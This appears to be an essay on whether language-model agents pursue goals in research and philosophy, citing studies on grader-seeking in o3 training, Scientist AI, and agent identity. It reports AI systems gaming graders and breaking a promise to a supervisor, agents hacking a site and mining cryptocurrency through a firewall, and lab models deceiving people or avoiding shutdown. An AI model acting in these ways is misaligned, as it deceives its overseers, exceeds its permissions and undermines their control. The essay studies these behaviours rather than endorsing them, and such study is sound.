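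The probe result doesn't show that the goal is an objective feature of the model. Arghal and colleagues chose the goal, put it in the instructions and trained the probe to find it. The probe finds the location of the goal square, but a model may represent that location without wanting to reach it. The useless key is more informative, because the model was drawn to it although nobody had asked for it. But this doesn't show whether the model was drawn to keys, to game objects in general or to anything unusual on the grid.

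The study also covers one fairly small model acting alone in a grid, so the problem of the two mice remains. And it relies on knowing the best move from every square, while in research or philosophy it is rarely possible to know the best move.

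## Whether research and philosophising are goal-directed tasks

A system can pursue a goal without knowing the best way to reach it. Alpöge was plainly trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody could have listed the right steps in advance. It is much less clear whether a model that writes an essay on free will because somebody asked for one is trying to do anything.

Someone who wants to know whether a chemical causes cancer has to break the question into smaller ones, such as whether it damages DNA. She has to divide her money between them, try again when a batch of cells dies for some unrelated reason, and decide when she has enough evidence to stop. None of these decisions makes sense without a goal. *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (van Lier, 2023) adopts a definition of an experiment from the philosopher Claus Beisbart that requires a goal.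 Under this definition, a person is experimenting on something only if she intervenes on it, observes it, and does both to learn how it behaves. Someone who spills acid on a rock and notices it fizzing has not done an experiment, because she didn't spill the acid to learn about the rock.

Van Lier does not, however, require machines to have an aim. A technology plays an active part in research if it can intervene and observe by itself, even if scientists are only using it as an instrument. One example is a program that detects and corrects errors in a quantum computer during an experiment, though the program has so far worked only in simulations. So research as a whole can have a goal even if some of the things that contribute to it do not.

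Research and philosophising are arguably not goal-directed tasks, because a model can write a hypothesis or an essay in one continuous run of prediction, without meeting obstacles or needing to seek any effect on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that only learns to estimate how likely a photo is to show a cat has no such preference. On this view, a model that has only learned to predict human text has no such preference either, even if the text is a good philosophy essay.

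But hardly anyone asks such a model for essays. Bengio and colleagues say that posttraining typically makes models goal-directed, and that even a model without posttraining can serve a goal if the scaffold puts the goal in the prompt and carries out the actions the model writes. So the argument from prediction shows that an essay could be written without a goal, but not that chatbots write theirs that way.

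Where a goal came from doesn't settle who is pursuing it, since employees get most of their goals from their employers and pursue them all the same. Some people still say that any goal belongs to the person who typed the request. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this an "old reflex" and answers that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, which is weak evidence because drivers ask the same about their satnavs. A better example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because another agent had given them that goal. One could still ask where that agent got the goal, but the answer wouldn't settle who was pursuing it.

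### Five tests and four cases

Five rough questions are easier to apply to real research than the formal measures of goal-directedness:

- **Stated end:** Did anyone say what the work was meant to achieve?
- **Success criterion:** Was there a way to tell whether it had succeeded?
- **Response to feedback:** Did results along the way change what the system did next?
- **Choice of subgoals:** Did the system decide which smaller problems to work on?
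- **Persistence:** Did it carry on after setbacks when it could have stopped?

| | Essay from one prompt | Repeated repair of a definition | Riemann proof | Viral enzyme search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but broad |
| Success criterion | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Response to feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of subgoals | Doubtful | No | Yes, with Alpöge | Yes |
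| Persistence | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

These answers are about the model and its scaffold together, and they are not equally informative. *Math for AI safety* puts a thermostat at the bottom of a scale of agency, below a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead, and a human being, who chooses and revises goals over decades. Yet a thermostat has a set temperature, can tell when the room has reached it, responds to feedback and keeps working all winter. It clearly fails only the test of choosing subgoals, so that test is the most informative of the five.

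A reader can judge the essay, but the model normally finishes writing before it receives any feedback. A reasoning model may also plan its sections before writing, which looks like choosing subgoals, but it is unclear whether the plan guides the essay. A researcher could test this by changing one of the planned objections and checking whether the model writes the new one.

In principle, definition repair has a criterion for success, which is that the definition has no counterexamples, but the models were too lenient as judges to tell when they had met it. The software told them when to attack a definition and when to repair it, so they didn't choose their own subgoals. They carried on long after the definitions had stopped improving, but unlike a researcher who persists, they had no way to stop.

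Lean gave the Riemann proof a very clear criterion for success, and Claude suggested important steps. Claude's persistence is in doubt because Alpöge was guiding the work, so it is hard to say who kept it going. After Claude's attempt at the hypothesis failed in August, a person found a new approach.

The enzyme search did best on subgoals, because the agents chose their own tasks, including the side investigation that found the repeats. Its criterion for success was looser, since people decided which of the reports mattered. The search lasted 21.5 hours but consisted of 949 sessions, so whether it counts as persistent depends on whether a long series of sessions can amount to one agent.

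The two scientific cases pass more tests than the two philosophical ones, but this is due more to how people set up the work than to the subject. Most of OpenAI's October mathematics reportedly came from single prompts. Conversely, if someone gave an agent a week to work on free will and let it choose which objections to pursue and which drafts to throw away, it could pass every test except the one for a success criterion.

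In all four cases, people chose the goal. A theoretical article, *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), argues that agentic systems can evaluate and revise their own goals as well as carry out goals given to them. The enzyme agents came closest to doing this. They revised their list of tasks, but didn't decide to study something other than reverse transcriptases.

### The goal when nobody can check success

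A model writing about free will might be aiming at the truth, at pleasing the reader or at a high mark. If all three aims lead to the same essay, we can't tell from the essay which one the model had. As with the mouse and the cheddar, the remedy is to change the situation so that different aims would lead to different essays.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with graders, the automated processes that score a model's answers, for example during training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

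A model that reads about a grader in its prompt may infer that it is being tested, so the researchers changed its beliefs by training it on thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks they wrote about what graders and other parties prefer. One copy of the model learned, for instance, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preferences over users'. A negative score would mean that it favours users' preferences.

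*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the full paper on the study. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four successive stages of a single o3 training run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages favoured the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The scores changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties.

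The effect also appeared in a test that didn't involve punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| It believed the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty | 40% | 87% |
| It believed the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished | 24% | 9% |

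The late-stage model broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing as it had before reading any of the documents. Only learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

This is good evidence that training can give a model an aim that its developers didn't intend. But it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the rise was smaller and less certain on some of the coding tests. The researchers considered whether the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this didn't explain the results. Since the run left out safety training, the percentages are also weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way.

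The study did not cover philosophy, where the problem could be worse. When Lean is the grader, passing its check is almost the same as proving the theorem. But a person or another model grades an essay, and may give higher marks for length or a confident tone. A model that sought the grader's approval would then write essays that look well argued, whether or not they are. Researchers could test for this with two copies of a model. They would teach one copy that graders reward taking a side while users want balance, teach the other the reverse, and compare the essays the two copies write.

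Even a model that ignored the grader in such a test might not be aiming at the truth. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that wanting a high reward on the current task is only one of several motives that training might plausibly produce. So when nobody can check whether a model has succeeded, it may still have a goal, just as a student who writes only to please the examiner has one. But it becomes hard to establish that the model's goal is to answer the question.

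### Goals that nobody designed

In *Goals Without Authors*, LawZero, a nonprofit organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. Developers create explicit agency by putting a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until it has finished. Implicit agency involves aims that appear without anyone intending them. The five tests mostly detect explicit agency. O3's preference for the grader would be an example of implicit agency.

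LawZero traces implicit agency to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people who have goals, including bad ones. Posttraining with rewards then pushes it to act more like a coherent agent. For example, researchers at Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used its processors to mine cryptocurrency. In several laboratory experiments, models deceived people or tried to avoid being shut down.

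The o3 study supports this account's claim about rewards, because it compared stages of the same training run. The other examples show that unwanted behaviour occurs, but not that it has a single cause. As LawZero acknowledges, some of the experiments also put models in contrived situations, such as telling a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then blocking its way. A model that breaks a rule under those instructions may be taking the goal it was given too literally, without having acquired one of its own.

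### An AI that explains without wanting anything

If the usual way of training on human text and rewards is the problem, one answer is to train a system differently. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and is meant to remove the goals.

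It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely at the outset. The other part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. If two equally credible theories imply a 10% and a 90% chance that a drug is harmful, the answer is 50%. A system that picked either theory would be overconfident.

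*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements. Developers would label most text as something a particular person said, so that the system treats a stated goal as a fact to explain and not as an example to follow. Training would also ignore the effects of the system's answers on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the second requirement with the example of a footballer who wants to correctly predict the result of a World Cup match in which he is playing for Brazil. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. Training that never rewards a system for the consequences of its predictions gives it no incentive to make them come true this way.

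The obvious objection is that useful inquiry requires choosing experiments, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can work out which experiments would be most informative, and people can carry them out. Suppose a plant is wilting, and the two equally likely explanations are a fungus and a lack of water. Both predict that an untreated plant will keep wilting, so waiting a week wouldn't help distinguish them. A perfect test for the fungus would show which is right. The system can recommend that test by comparing probabilities, without preferring either result.

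This reply works for choosing between experiments once someone has fixed the question. But someone has to decide what is worth knowing, since a program could gain plenty of information by counting grains of sand. Science also includes steps that reveal nothing by themselves. Galileo learned nothing about Jupiter by grinding a lens, and a system that always picked the most informative next step would never build a telescope. It would have to plan several steps ahead to recognise that the lens was useful, and Bengio's group think goals could re-emerge through planning. They warn, for instance, that a system designing experiments might tamper with the source of its information.

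Their 2026 paper responds by putting any agency the work needs, including for creative thought, into the scaffold, where people can inspect it. The predictor would then check proposed actions for harm. Much of the objection stands, because the whole system would be pursuing a goal even if the predictor wasn't. But the part that understands the world might still need no goals of its own. Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice, since the paper gives requirements for labelling the text but no finished method.

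Even if a non-agentic system works, people may still want agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that ability and agency can be separated in theory, but expects economic pressure to favour systems that need less supervision. When the interviewer Robert Wiblin raised a similar point, Bengio answered that non-agentic predictors could first monitor existing agents, and that the next step would be to design an agent on the same principles.

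### Whether a goal needs a stable owner

Some researchers doubt that systems built on language models are agents in the ordinary sense. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that an agent must have a reasonably stable identity. Observers must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent within and across sessions, and its actions and descriptions must not contradict one another.

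Language models make all of this difficult. A model keeps no record of a conversation unless the software feeds the text back in. The same request can produce contradictory answers, and a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. The model also receives information about its surroundings only through descriptions in text or other data. Adding a memory helps, but Perrier and Bennett point out that shortening or rearranging the stored text may cause the agent to lose or reverse its earlier decisions.

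If each of the 949 sessions in the enzyme search was a separate agent, none persisted for long. If the whole system was one agent, its identity lay mostly in the scaffold and the records that linked the sessions. The definition game is an even stranger case, because in one version models from three companies took turns at random working on the same definition.

Bengio and colleagues make the weaker demand that a system have some lasting state to keep track of its goal, since it can't keep pursuing the goal without one. A written record could serve as that state. A laboratory can study the same disease for 30 years, even if every member leaves in that time, because new members read the old notebooks and take up the same question. Perrier and Bennett themselves accept that a corporation can have a stable identity through its institutions, without a body or a single mind. It is hard to see why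 a well-designed scaffold could never give a language model a stable identity too.

Several of the newer models that took over GPT-4o-mini's investment fund kept to its mistaken course, which is some evidence that a direction can outlast the model that set it. But the record they inherited passed on a mistake, which also supports the worry that such records are fragile.

Random variation is a smaller problem, since two mathematicians can look for the same proof in different ways. But if a slight rewording made an agent stop working on a theorem and do something else, the argument that it had the goal of proving the theorem would fail. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring this kind of stability before, during and after an agent is in use, which seems more useful than deciding in advance that no such system can be stable in this way.

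So a goal has to last as long as the task, but the same model need not hold it throughout. An essay may take only a few minutes, but philosophers often defend a position for years, answering their critics and sometimes admitting that they were wrong. That requires a person or system that still stands by what it said before. The philosophers who tried GPT-4 found that it would abandon an objection as soon as they pushed back.
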